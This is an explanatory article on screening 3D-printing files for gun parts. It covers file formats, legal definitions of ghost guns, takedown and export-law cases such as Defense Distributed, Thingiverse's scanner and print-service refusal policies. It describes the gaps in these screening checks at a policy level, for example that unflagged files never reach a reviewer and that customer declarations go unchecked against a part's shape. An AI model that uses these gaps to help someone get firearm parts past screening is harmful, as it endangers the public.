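# Screening 3D-printing design files for prohibited objects: the ghost-gun experience and AI-generated CAD models

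## How does a design file become a gun part?

A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital description, usually by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. The same printer can make a toy, a replacement knob or parts of a gun. Since 2013, when the first design for an all-plastic printed gun appeared online, governments, websites and manufacturers have tried to prevent people from printing gun parts without hindering other uses. Most of these efforts are some form of screening, in which a person or a program examines the design file before the object is printed and decides whether to allow the job.

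Screening has mostly relied on comparing files with copies of prohibited designs that someone has already drawn and shared. AI systems that produce three-dimensional models on request (generative CAD) may create designs for which the screener has no copy. How much this changes screening depends on what a design file contains, which is less than one might guess.

### From model to plastic

For example, a designer might use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw an L-shaped shelf bracket 60 mm long, 40 mm high and 4 mm thick, with two 5 mm screw holes. In most engineering programs, the CAD model is a list of operations: draw an L, stretch it to the right width, cut two holes, round the inner corner. Each operation stores its dimensions as numbers, so the designer can enlarge the holes by changing a 5 to a 6. The file can also hold the units, the material, a name such as "shelf bracket"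 and the other parts that the bracket fits. Even in this file, the intended use appears only in text that someone chose to type.

To print the bracket, the designer exports it as a mesh, most often an STL file, which describes only the object's surface (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*). The file is a long list of triangles, with coordinates for the three corners of each. A flat rectangular face needs two triangles. Triangles can't reproduce a round hole exactly, so the software substitutes a polygon. A 32-sided polygon departs from a circle of radius r by at most r(1 − cos(π/32)). For the bracket's screw holes, that is about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is finer than a home printer can reproduce.

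Exporting the design to STL preserves its shape almost intact but drops nearly everything else. The exported file omits the list of operations, the material and the neighbouring parts. It also omits the hole's specified size of 5, although a program can recover it by measuring the hole. The part's name survives only if someone puts it in the file name or a short header. An STL file does not state its units, so a corner at "60" could be 60 millimetres from the origin or 60 inches, which would make a bracket about a metre and a half long. Newer formats such as 3MF record units and can carry names, but they also leave out the editable history.

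The mesh then goes into a slicer, software that cuts it into horizontal layers and plans the nozzle's path through each one. At a layer height of 0.2 mm, a bracket 40 mm tall becomes 200 layers. The user decides which way up to print it, how solid to make it and whether it needs temporary supports. The slicer then writes G-code, a text file of movements, temperatures and quantities of plastic. Li and colleagues say that G-code contains all the information of the digital design, including shape, dimensions and volume. That is fair as far as geometry goes, and G-code also restores the real-world size, because the machine has to move a definite distance. But G-code doesn't describe the surface directly, so a program has to rebuild the bracket's shape from thousands of nozzle movements, with the supports and internal filling mixed in. Slicing the same bracket for two different printers also produces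 quite different G-code.

The last step is the printer's firmware, its built-in software. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025), a policy paper from a US gun-control group, describes how the G-code reaches the printer through cloud software, Wi-Fi or a USB connection, and how the firmware turns it into motion, heat and a flow of plastic. Firmware can carry out the instructions one at a time, without any model of the whole object. The printer produces a piece of plastic in the shape of a bracket, and the user decides whether to hold up a shelf with it.

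A gun part goes through exactly the same steps. Nothing in the format marks it out.

### Where a check could sit

Someone could examine a design at four points along this route, and the information available differs considerably among them.

| Place | The file | The customer | The finished part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | Full CAD model with dimensions and names; in generative CAD, also the user's request in words | An account if the software runs online, otherwise often nothing | Nothing; many models never leave the screen |
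| File-sharing site | Usually a mesh, with a title, description and pictures | The uploader's account, sometimes the downloader's | Only photographs that users post |
| Print service | The mesh or CAD model that the customer uploads | Name, payment details and delivery address | The part itself, in the hands of staff before it ships |
| Printer and its slicer | The mesh in the slicer, G-code in the printer | Little, perhaps an account with the printer's maker | The part while it forms, but not what the owner later does with it |

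Evidence about an object's purpose is most plentiful near the top of the table, where a title or typed request can reveal a use that isn't apparent from the mesh. Print services are unusual in that an employee can inspect the printed object and knows who is paying, but they handle only the jobs that people choose to send out.

The argument for checking at the printer is that it would reach jobs that other checks miss. Someone who prints at home may never use a print service or a file-sharing site, but every job has to pass through some slicer and some firmware. New York's 2026 law on printers follows this reasoning. Such checks would have to cover a very large number of machines. According to Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, the world had an estimated 30,000 3D printers in 2012 and has over 3 million now (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*).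 Everytown puts the price of a reliable entry-level model as low as $250.

### What the law counts as a gun part

A ghost gun is a privately made firearm without a serial number, whether its maker printed it, milled it from metal or assembled it from a kit. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which regulates guns in the United States, prefers the term "privately made firearm". Federal law requires a licence to make guns as a business, but generally not to make one for personal use. Many states are stricter. Eleven generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers on them, according to a count by Everytown that Lieb cites.

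The frame (on a pistol) or receiver (on a long gun) is the part that holds the firing mechanism, and US law treats it as the firearm. It carries the serial number, and a dealer must run a background check before selling one, even on its own. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* describes a rule, in force from August 2022, that updated the definitions of frame and receiver and clarified that some kits sold as loose parts were already legally firearms. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld ATF's authority to issue the rule.

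A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun, which normally fires once per trigger pull, fire continuously. It cannot shoot anything by itself, but federal law defines it as a machinegun even when it isn't installed in a gun. ATF includes these devices in its counts of privately made firearms.

All of these definitions depend on what a part does, but a mesh records only its shape. ATF can examine a physical object to determine its function. After agents found a printed pistol in a Wisconsin basement in November 2021, the agency's technical division examined it and determined that it functioned as a firearm. A screener has only the file and must infer function from geometry, often that of one piece out of many.

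### Why most printed guns are only partly printed

The most common kind of 3D-printed gun in the United States, according to Everytown, combines a printed frame or receiver with ordinary factory-made parts. Some guns are printed almost entirely, but the first of these, in 2013, fired one shot at a time and broke after a few shots.

Makers print the frame and buy the other parts partly because factory parts are stronger, but the law probably matters as much. Because the frame is legally the firearm, it is the part that carries a serial number and requires a background check. Federal law leaves most of the other parts unregulated, so a buyer can order them without either. Printing the frame therefore replaces the one component that would have left a record. Many European countries regulate more of the parts, and designers there have focused on guns that need no regulated components.

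In the United States, the printed piece is usually the part that the law regulates, so a check on printing has the right target, but it will never examine a complete gun.

The crime that brought printed guns to wide attention follows the American pattern. On 4 December 2024 Luigi Mangione shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel. WHYY's *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges* reports that police arrested Mangione in Pennsylvania five days later with a 3D-printed pistol in his backpack, and that investigators said it matched the murder weapon. Everytown describes a homemade gun with a printed frame and silencer. On 14 August 2026 Mangione told a federal court that he had used a printer "to make part of a gun" (Good Morning America, 2026).

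Mangione pleaded guilty to two stalking counts, which carry up to life in prison. Judge Margaret Garnett is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*). The state charges of murder and weapons offences are still open, and the trial on them will not begin before 10 December (Fisher, 2026, *Luigi Mangione's NYS trial postponed in the killing of United Healthcare CEO*). On that day, the state court will consider the defence's argument that New York's double-jeopardy law rules out a second prosecution.

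### How many there are

Nobody has a national count of printed guns. The most commonly cited figure is ATF's count of suspected privately made firearms that police recovered and submitted for tracing, which combines printed guns with kit-built ones. That count was 1,629 in 2017, 8,504 in 2020, 19,273 in 2021, 27,232 in 2022 and 27,490 in 2023. ATF could not report properly on 3D-printed guns until it improved its tracing system in August 2024.

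ATF itself points out most of the count's other weaknesses. Police forces differ in what they submit, and ATF thinks they hold many more such guns than they send in. Officers have also become better at recognising these guns, which raises the count even if people aren't making more. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* adds that traced guns are not a random sample, and that not every traced gun was used in a crime.

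These totals include conversion devices, of which ATF counted 2,924 in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the total falls from about 24,300 to about 21,700. The subtraction is rough, since ATF's own breakdown by type of weapon puts fewer items in that category, but it suggests that the total looks flat after 2022 because a steep rise in conversion devices offset a decline in homemade guns themselves. Privately made firearms are a small share of all crime guns. There were 37,980 of them from 2017 to 2021, compared with more than 1.9 million traced guns over the same years, or about 2%.

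The usual source for printed guns is Everytown's data from city police departments. Everytown (2025) announced that recoveries had risen "nearly 1,000 percent" in five years across 20 cities. Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) gives the counts as 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. That is an increase of 916%, or roughly tenfold, from a very low base. The percentage is often quoted without the base. It appears near the top of a news release from the Harris County District Attorney's Office, *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers*, which urges three companies to block gun parts on their machines. Because the data cover the same 20 cities throughout, the rise does not come from more cities reporting, though better recognition by police could account for some of it.

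The rise in printed guns still looks real, and it has come while other ghost guns have declined. Everytown found that recoveries of one leading brand of kit gun fell 43% between 2022 and 2024. In San Diego County, recoveries of all ghost guns fell from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024 (Times of San Diego, 2025). In New York City, printed guns rose from 33 to 123 over the same two years.

New York police seized 10 ghost guns of all kinds in 2020 and 293 in 2025, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). By 10 August 2026 they had seized 199 for the year, about 6% of all the guns they had taken. That was up from 168 at the same point in 2025 but well down from 304 in 2024. A police spokesperson credited the fall since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits and laws that restrict shipping ghost guns into the city, but said that printed ones were still increasing.

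As kits become harder to buy, some people seem to be printing guns instead. Everytown interprets the trend this way. David Pucino, legal director of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control group, in effect agrees: he told Michigan Public that printed guns are growing fastest where gun laws are strongest. People have less reason to print a gun where an ordinary one is easy to get.

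## Have bans and takedowns kept gun files out of circulation?

Bans and takedowns have not kept gun files out of circulation. Anyone who prints a frame instead of buying a kit needs a design file, and governments tried to control these files first. In February 2026, nearly thirteen years after the first takedown, California sued a group of websites and their backers. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of giving the code for printed guns, conversion devices and large magazines to people without a manufacturing licence.

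The bans have still had some effect. They pushed at least one well-known publisher to check its customers, and they have probably made gun files harder to find by accident.

### Defense Distributed and the State Department

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes design files for guns, posted files for the first all-plastic printed pistol. Within days the US State Department sent the company a letter telling it to take them down. Federal export rules treated guns, and the technical data for making them, as munitions that nobody could export without a licence, and the department considered posting files on an open web page to be an export to every country at once. The company complied, but other people had already copied the files to sites that the letter did not bind.

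In 2015 the company sued, arguing that the demand censored speech. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, refused to let it publish the files while the case went on. The court reasoned in part that wrongly holding the files back would only delay the company, while wrongly releasing them would leave them online more or less forever. Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that the Supreme Court declined to step in.

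In mid-2018, the State Department reversed its position and agreed in a settlement to exempt the files from its export rules and let Defense Distributed publish them. The company put them back online at the end of July. A group of states immediately sued in Seattle, where a federal judge blocked the exemption within days. In 2019 the judge set it aside, mainly because the department had not properly explained the change.

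It is uncertain how many people got the files in the meantime. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that "millions of downloads" followed the postings of 2012–13 and 2018. They have an interest in a large number, since it makes any ban look pointless, and making a gun takes much more than downloading a file. But even a small fraction of that figure would be far more copies than anyone could retrieve.

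*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company kept fighting after the settlement and that New Jersey became its main opponent. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by New Jersey residents. Judge Krause of the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, describes how the company responded (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). It took the files off its website by 31 July, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November. In November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute the files to unlicensed people in the state. The company resumed online distribution in 2020, but with encrypted transfers and a screening step that turns away unlicensed New Jersey residents and anyone outside the United States.

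The files were available on an open web page, then by mail, and then, after a gap of more than a year, on a website that checks its visitors.

### Gun files under export rules

In January 2020 the federal government tried a second time to take gun files off the munitions list. It moved most non-military firearms, with their technical data, from the State Department's rules to the export controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A federal judge blocked the part about printed guns three days before it was due to start. An appeals court reversed that order in April 2021, and the change took full effect on 26 May 2021, according to BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021).

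The move did not free the files. Normally, information that anyone can read on a public website counts as published, and export rules leave it alone. Section 734.7(c) of the Commerce rules removes that exemption from a file if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver;
- someone makes it available by posting it on the internet;
- it is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

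Anyone who wants to post such a file openly needs a licence, and BIS's policy is to refuse. BIS gives the same reason the State Department gave in 2013, that a worldwide posting also reaches embargoed countries and banned buyers. Posting without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

The word "ready" causes most of the difficulty. G-code plainly qualifies. BIS also treats a file as ready if software can turn it into machine instructions with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation" from the user. That definition rules out most of the argument that a CAD model or a mesh is only a drawing because it still has to go through a slicer. Slicing a typical mesh requires close to minimal input, although choosing the orientation and supports takes some skill, and a publisher could dispute whether that is minimal. Anyone unsure can ask BIS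 to classify the file.

The rule restricts Americans in the United States much less. BIS accepts that a publisher may serve people in the United States and Canada without a licence if it actually knows who and where they are. A box that visitors tick to declare their nationality is not enough. But an export rule can't make the publisher ask why an American customer wants a receiver. BIS also repeats an earlier statement by the two departments that making or possessing a printed gun at home is outside their authority.

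BIS also claims authority over files that were online before the rule began, however many times people have already downloaded them. Each person who reposts one needs a separate licence. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone who reposts a file without a licence, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have.

### Is a gun file speech?

New Jersey's law goes further than the export rule because it covers files that Americans share with each other. This also opens it to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The challenge began in 2018, but no appeals court ruled on the speech question until 2026, largely because the courts disagreed about where to hear the case. A Texas judge sent the claims to New Jersey in 2021. A year later, the Fifth Circuit decided that this was a mistake, but it no longer had the power to reverse the transfer, and the New Jersey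 court refused three times to return the claims.

On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the challenge without deciding whether gun files are speech. The distinction between coverage and protection helps explain how. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies to the regulated thing at all, and a court asks this first. Only if it applies does the court consider protection, where the state must justify its law.

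Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code. It relied on court decisions from around 2000 about encryption programs and software that unlocked DVDs. In the decision most favorable to its argument, *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but experts use to communicate.

Krause found the comparison to a musical score attractive but rejected it. She reasoned that writing a score never makes anything happen, while code can perform a task without expressing an idea to anyone. Nor is the capacity to teach enough to make something speech, since a bank robbery teaches onlookers how to rob a bank and no court would call it speech for that reason. She thought a closer parallel was the aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product, much like a compass, because pilots rely on it rather than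 weigh its content.

A court deciding coverage must therefore consider the code's technical nature, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code communicates. The company's complaint included few of these facts. It grouped design files with text files about gun laws, though New Jersey had never banned the text files, and it did not identify which files could program a printer. The company asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value but did not explain how. The lower court had offered it a chance to add the missing facts, and it had declined.

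Commentators have drawn different lessons from the ruling. Everytown Law, the legal arm of the gun-control group Everytown, overstated the decision in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of free-speech protection, because the judges accepted that some code is covered. A better-prepared complaint about the same files could still succeed at this first step.

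Blackman and Flores have asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. They argue mainly that the First Amendment should still apply when code also does something, and that courts should consider what the code does when they decide whether the state has justified its law. They point out that courts treat threats and incitement as speech and then decide when the government may punish them. They add that a gun file does nothing by itself, because someone has to supply more software, a machine, material and judgement. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that joined the case, likens publishing the files to publishing a book (The Shooting Wire, 2026, *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit*).

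The argument that gun files do nothing by themselves is a fair answer to one of Krause's comparisons, the computer virus, but it is weaker for a file that needs only a few printer settings. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit had already held that a brief human step, such as a click, does not turn a program's function into speech.

Under that approach, the formats a design passes through on its way to the printer might be treated differently. An engineer can open a CAD model, follow the list of operations and learn how its designer solved a problem, much as a programmer reads source code. Hardly anyone reads G-code for ideas. A mesh falls between them, because its coordinates mean nothing to a reader, but it displays as a picture when opened. Krause noted that design files may not fit the old categories neatly, but did not pursue the point.

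Even if the First Amendment covers gun files, New Jersey's law might still stand. The Second Circuit held that the DVD code was speech but upheld the law against distributing it because that law was aimed at what the code did. New Jersey could make the same argument about a file used to make a receiver. The Third Circuit never reached this issue, so the state has yet to show that its law is narrow enough.

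The company's other arguments also failed. It said nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The judges answered that the law covers a narrow class of digital models, and that the test is whether a file can be used this way, whatever other uses it has. A design with a second, innocent use can therefore still be illegal to distribute. A Second Amendment claim failed because nobody in the case alleged that they had tried to print a gun and been unable to.

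As of 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to take the case. New Jersey first declined to respond to the petition, but the Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November.

The Third Circuit's approach has spread. Days after California filed its suit, one of the defendants, a Florida company, responded with its own First Amendment suit, calling its guides, photographs and design files "expressive works and technical instructions" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*). On 27 February, in the company's case against San Francisco's city attorney, a federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's list of factors and refused temporary relief, again citing a lack of facts about the files. Blackman and Flores cite that ruling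 as a reason for the Supreme Court to act soon.

Defense Distributed did win a case in August 2026, when a federal judge permanently barred ATF from enforcing parts of its frame-or-receiver rule against the company and the foundation's members, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reports. The case was about when a piece of plastic legally becomes a firearm, not about files.

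### Giving someone a file, or having one

American laws on gun files generally punish distribution, while Singapore and the Australian state of New South Wales also punish possession.

| Place | What the law or bill forbids | Who is exempt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (export rule) | Posting a printer-ready file for a gun, frame or receiver openly online | Holders of a BIS licence, which BIS's policy is to refuse | Prison, fines |
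| New Jersey | Distributing files that may program a printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component to people in the state | Recipients with a manufacturer's licence or registration | Second-degree crime |
| California, Civil Code 3273.61 | Distributing gun-making code to people in the state | Mainly recipients with a manufacturer's licence | Civil lawsuit |
| New York (Senate bill of April 2026) | Intentionally distributing such files to people in the state | Recipients with the required gunsmith's and federal licences | Class A misdemeanour |
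| New South Wales | Possessing a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or milling machine | Licensed makers, police on duty | Up to 14 years in prison |
| Singapore, since July 2025 | Possessing a digital blueprint for a gun without authorisation | People with authorisation | Criminal offence |

New York enacted its own file provisions in 2026. The bill in the table, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the penal law and the criminal procedure law* (2026), was one proposal from that spring. It named STL files, whereas New Jersey uses the broader phrase "digital model". It would also have added distribution of gun files to the offences for which police can seek a wiretap, which suggests that its drafters expected trouble finding the distributors.

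New Jersey defines "distribute" very broadly, to include giving, lending, displaying and offering, whether or not money changes hands. The definition covers both a hobbyist who sends a file to a friend and a company with a website. In practice, a law against distribution works best on people and companies that can be identified and found and have something to lose, such as Defense Distributed, which changed its behaviour. It works less well on anonymous uploaders in other countries.

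Police can enforce a possession law without finding the source of a file, because having a copy is itself the offence. But they have to search the suspect's computer to find it, and they will usually need some other reason to do that. Such a law is therefore more useful for charging people whom police already suspect than for reducing the supply of files. It may also let police step in before anyone has printed anything, which is an advantage over a law against making guns. But unless the exemptions are good, it can catch a curious person, a journalist or a researcher who never meant to print the file. In Singapore, the possession law also applies to print services.

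All these laws assume that a file exists for someone to share or keep, so they apply less clearly to a design that an AI system generates for its user.

### Thingiverse

File-sharing sites can remove files without waiting for a court. Thingiverse, a site for sharing printable designs, banned guns long before 2025. Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection* describes it as the world's oldest and largest such site, and many schools use it. The site's rules forbid functional firearms, critical gun parts and accessories that make a gun more lethal, but allow costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas.

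Despite the ban, New York investigations led to gun files on the site, and in 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, pressed the site to do more. He had already written in March to Creality, a Chinese printer maker, asking it to remove weapon files from its own file-sharing site and to stop its machines from printing weapons.

Thingiverse responded by adding a program that scans uploads and flags suspicious designs. A staff member then decides whether to remove each flagged design. "A human will always be the one to decide if something should be removed," Arun Chapman, who writes the company's blog, told Tom's Hardware.

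The site needs a human reviewer because it allows props, and a replica pistol for a film costume can look more like a gun than a real receiver does. The program uses only the upload, while a person can also read the title and description, look at the photographs and see what else the user has posted. This should keep many props from being removed by mistake. The reviewer can't catch a gun part that the program fails to flag, however, because only flagged files are sent for review. Thingiverse described a check on uploads, so it is also unclear how thoroughly it has searched the designs already in its library.

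The company gave Tom's Hardware no figures for designs flagged or removed, and mentioned no outside audit. A count of removals alone wouldn't settle much, because a high number could result from effective screening or from more people uploading gun files. To judge whether the new system is better than the old ban, one would need to know how long each design stayed up, how many people downloaded it first, how often staff overruled the program, and what an independent searcher could still find afterwards. The available information shows only that the site now looks for gun files as well as forbidding them.

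### What removal has achieved

A 2013 takedown removed the files from the company that designed them but did not remove the copies. In 2018 a threat from New Jersey turned a free download into a mail-order purchase for a few months, and the law that followed led to a screened website. The export rule has kept law-abiding companies from offering printer-ready gun files worldwide, but most Americans can still get them. Gun files appeared on Thingiverse despite its ban. None of these measures made the designs scarce, and California's lawsuit alleges that people were still distributing them in 2026 despite a state law against it.

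We can't tell from the available figures whether the measures reduced the number of printed guns. The tenfold rise in Everytown's city data doesn't prove that they failed, because nobody knows how many printed guns there would have been if every design had stayed easily available on popular sites. The decline of kits may also account for part of the rise.

Comparing states adds little evidence. No baseline exists for measuring how New Jersey changed after its November 2018 law relative to a similar state without one. ATF could not report properly on printed guns until August 2024, and Everytown's series starts in 2020. Files also cross state lines more easily than guns do, which reduces the difference between a state with a law and its neighbours.

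Defenders of removal can reasonably argue that the extra effort of finding a file could matter even if the file is still available elsewhere and a determined buyer can get it. Many people who might print a gun are not determined, such as a teenager browsing a site that the school recommended, or someone angry this week who will have calmed down by next month. Some of them will give up if the file isn't where they first look.

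In the New Jersey case, members of the Second Amendment Foundation, which opposes the state's law, say that the threat of prosecution keeps them from freely receiving and republishing gun files. If that is true, the law deters some people, but they would rather sue than break it and are presumably not the ones New Jersey most wanted to stop. Knowing how many impulsive or inexperienced users give up would settle the argument, but neither side has produced that figure.

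The case for removing gun files is therefore strongest at large general sites, where people come across things they weren't looking for and where removal has little effect on other users as long as prop files stay up. The case gets weaker the more a user knows what to look for. Someone willing to spend an evening searching has probably been able to find a gun file at any time since 2013.

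## What do commercial print services refuse, and how do they check?

Someone with a gun file who doesn't own a printer, or who wants the part in steel, can upload the file to a print service, which makes the part and ships it. The established services refuse guns and gun parts, and they generally say so in writing. They disclose much less about how their staff recognise a gun part.

These refusals have a legal basis even in the United States, where many customers could lawfully print the same part at home. FacFox, a manufacturer with factories in China that sells worldwide, reminds customers in its *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon* (2023) that the freedom to make a gun without a licence does not extend to sale or distribution. A print service that made a receiver for a paying customer would be making a firearm for distribution, whatever the customer meant to do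 with it.

### From upload to delivery

Shapeways, a print service that began inside the Dutch electronics company Philips in 2007, has published its procedures in unusual detail. Its terms and conditions (Shapeways, 2023) require customers to open an account with accurate identification and contact details. By uploading a file, a customer certifies that it breaks no federal law, including firearms law. The customer chooses a material and quantity, gives a delivery address and pays. Shapeways then confirms the order by email, makes the object and sends it by courier. It can cancel an order at any point, even after accepting it, and its listed reasons include the destination.

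The automatic check looks for weaknesses in the design. Shapeways' *Automatic Checks* lists walls too thin to survive printing and packing, hollow models with no hole to let spare powder out, and parts that stick out and could snap off. These checks cover only whether a printer can make the object, so a well-designed gun part passes as easily as a shelf bracket.

A print service learns no more about a part's purpose when it quotes a price. Xometry, an American company that passes jobs on to a network of outside manufacturers, instantly calculates a price from an uploaded model. After a customer accepts an offer, Xometry's *Terms and Conditions* for Europe give the company three working days to check whether any of those manufacturers can make the product. A customer may therefore have a price, and even a contract, before anyone has opened the file.

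When Shapeways rewrote its rules in 2015, its lawyer, Weinberg, explained in *SW Policy Update Post* that every model would go through a content check at the same time as a separate printability check. Flagged models went to a Trust and Safety team, which usually made the decision but could pass hard cases to the legal department. Weinberg did not explain whether a person or a program did the first check, or what caused a model to be flagged. The first check was important because the Trust and Safety team never saw a model that passed it.

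Staff can also catch a prohibited object after it is printed. FacFox refunds the customer if it finds a weapon part before confirming the order, but if it finds the part in the security check before dispatch, it destroys the part and keeps the money. Shapeways also refunds orders it refuses before printing. If its staff notice a prohibited object later, the company does not ship it and the customer may not get a full refund.

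Handling a printed part mostly gives a print service's workers a better look at the shape already in the design file. Weinberg wrote that in most cases the company's staff "do not really know what we are printing". They didn't test finished objects either, because they didn't necessarily know how the customer expected them to function. ATF's technicians, by contrast, can establish whether a part works as a firearm.

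A print service has a clearer advantage over a home printer's firmware because it has information about the customer and the order that the firmware lacks. It knows the customer's name, payment details and address. It also knows the material, which can matter because a pistol-shaped object in brittle decorative plastic is less worrying than a small mechanical part in steel. It may have earlier orders to compare with the new one, and FacFox uses such records to suspend customers who repeatedly upload disguised weapon parts. Staff can also write to the customer to ask what the part is for, which the firmware cannot do.

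### Shapeways' weapons rules

The latest dated version of Shapeways' weapons rules is from 24 February 2021 (Shapeways, 2021). The company that wrote them no longer exists. According to Shapeways' *What is the timeline of SW history?*, the American parent filed for liquidation on 2 July 2024. Later that month, managers from its Dutch factory and two of the original founders bought the Dutch assets and traded as Manuevo, then acquired the Shapeways name and website in November. They have kept the old blog posts online, with a warning that anything from before August 2024 may be out of date. The 2021 rules are the best available guide to what Shapeways refuses, though the new owners may apply them differently.

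| Shapeways refuses | Shapeways makes |
|---|---|
| Guns, and any part that a gun needs to load and fire safely | External accessories such as scopes, mounts and tripods |
| Grips with a built-in magazine well | Other grips |
| Realistic replicas, airsoft and paintball guns, and their parts | Costume guns that nobody could reasonably confuse with real ones |
| Magazines and conversion-kit parts, including those for replicas and gun games | Tools |
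| Silencers and other parts whose manufacture the law specifically regulates | |
| Switchblades, disguised blades, brass knuckles, metal throwing stars, metal swords over 50 cm | Most other knives and swords, and blunt props |

Most of the gun rules depend on what a part does, so a reviewer has to know whether a gun could fire without it. The company's staff often don't know this. The distinction can also be fine. For example, a grip is normally an accessory, but one that includes the magazine well, the opening that holds the magazine, counts as a working part of the gun. Weinberg added that clarification to *Mature Tagging on Shapeways* in a later update, which suggests that the 2015 wording had left room for doubt.

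The rules judge replicas by appearance and length, and a gun replica longer than 10 cm is likely to go to extra review. The 10 cm figure predates the current rules. Before 2015, Shapeways treated anything that resembled a weapon or weapon accessory as inappropriate, except for miniatures of up to 10 cm. Length is somewhat useful for sorting replicas because software can measure it without recognizing the object, and 10 cm is long enough for a toy soldier's rifle but too short for most props that could be used to threaten a shop assistant. But length does not show whether a part works. The ban on working parts applies at any size, including to small parts such as conversion devices.

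The old rule must have been easy to apply, since a reviewer only had to notice that something looked like a weapon, but it also excluded a lot of harmless work. In 2015, Shapeways began to accept most knives and swords, more costume accessories, and gun accessories unrelated to a gun's core function. Weinberg mentioned a shop on the site that sold camera mounts and would no longer have to worry about being flagged. He said the remaining bans came largely from laws against making, selling or possessing the items.

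The more permissive rules require more judgement for each order. A reviewer has to decide whether someone would mistake a costume pistol for a real one, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

Designers can ask for that judgement in advance by emailing the Trust and Safety team a finished model, an unfinished one or just an idea. The team tells them whether the rules allow it or, if the idea is too vague for a decision, how it will judge the final version. Weinberg's *Spring Policy Updates* made this advance check a regular service in 2016, after a trial period, and stated that customers might lose money on prohibited objects that staff caught after printing. The check probably prevents more wrongful refusals than gun parts, because a prop maker about to pay for a large piece has good reason to use it, while someone who wants an illegal part does not.

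### How other services draw the line

Sculpteo, a French service, explains its reasons in more detail than its rules. In *Why we don't 3D print guns at Sculpteo*, company blogger Lucie_Sculpteo (2018) wrote that the company would not print guns or any gun parts, because printed guns are untraceable, need no background check and can pass through metal detectors. The blogger also wrote that owning a firearm is strictly illegal in France, which is wrong, since hunters and sport shooters there can own guns with the right permits. Sculpteo doesn't need that argument, because a private company can turn down work it finds objectionable.

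Materialise, the Belgian company behind the online service i.materialise, relies on this freedom more openly. According to its *What type of 3D parts are prohibited from being printed?*, the company refuses firearms, their components and any other model intended for the weapons industry, as well as models that raise "ethical concerns", such as card-skimming devices and working keys. Such a broad rule lets staff stop a dangerous object that nobody thought to list, but customers with unusual hobbies can't tell from it what to expect.

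FacFox has the strictest written policy of these companies. Besides guns and their components, it bans combat knives, paintball guns, BB guns and even toys that fire foam darts. Much of this is due to Chinese law, which prohibits making and selling imitation guns as well as real ones. Under the Chinese standard that FacFox translates for its customers, an object counts as an imitation gun if it meets any one of three tests. One test is that it has the shape and colour of a real gun and is between half and the full length of the original. A replica of a 20 cm pistol would be long enough to meet this test at 10 cm.

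A relative size limit like this addresses the risk of mistaking an imitation for a real gun better than Shapeways' fixed 10 cm limit, but a reviewer must first work out which gun the model imitates. Another of the Chinese tests depends on the energy of whatever the object fires, which no one can determine from a mesh. FacFox avoids both problems by refusing all imitation guns.

### What Xometry does with a customer's declaration

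Xometry refers anyone who asks whether it makes firearms to a separate Firearms Policy. Its export procedure covers a wider class of sensitive parts and uses what customers declare about their own files.

Xometry's procedure covers the State Department's export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department's, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When customers request a quote, they tell the company whether either set of rules restricts their project. If a customer selects nothing, but a drawing or purchase order contains export-restriction language, Xometry pauses the job regardless of where the part was to be made. Staff then ask the customer for an export classification number or an email stating that the project is not export-controlled. When in doubt, they treat the job as ITAR, and they never send a project clearly marked as ITAR to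 a supplier outside the ITAR system.

This procedure finds contradictions between two things the customer provided. It works well when an engineer has forgotten to tick a box, but it doesn't check the declaration against the shape of the part, so it would miss a false statement that is consistent throughout the paperwork. The procedure also has a different aim from a gun ban. Export rules restrict who may receive the drawing, so an approved supplier can make a properly declared weapon part.

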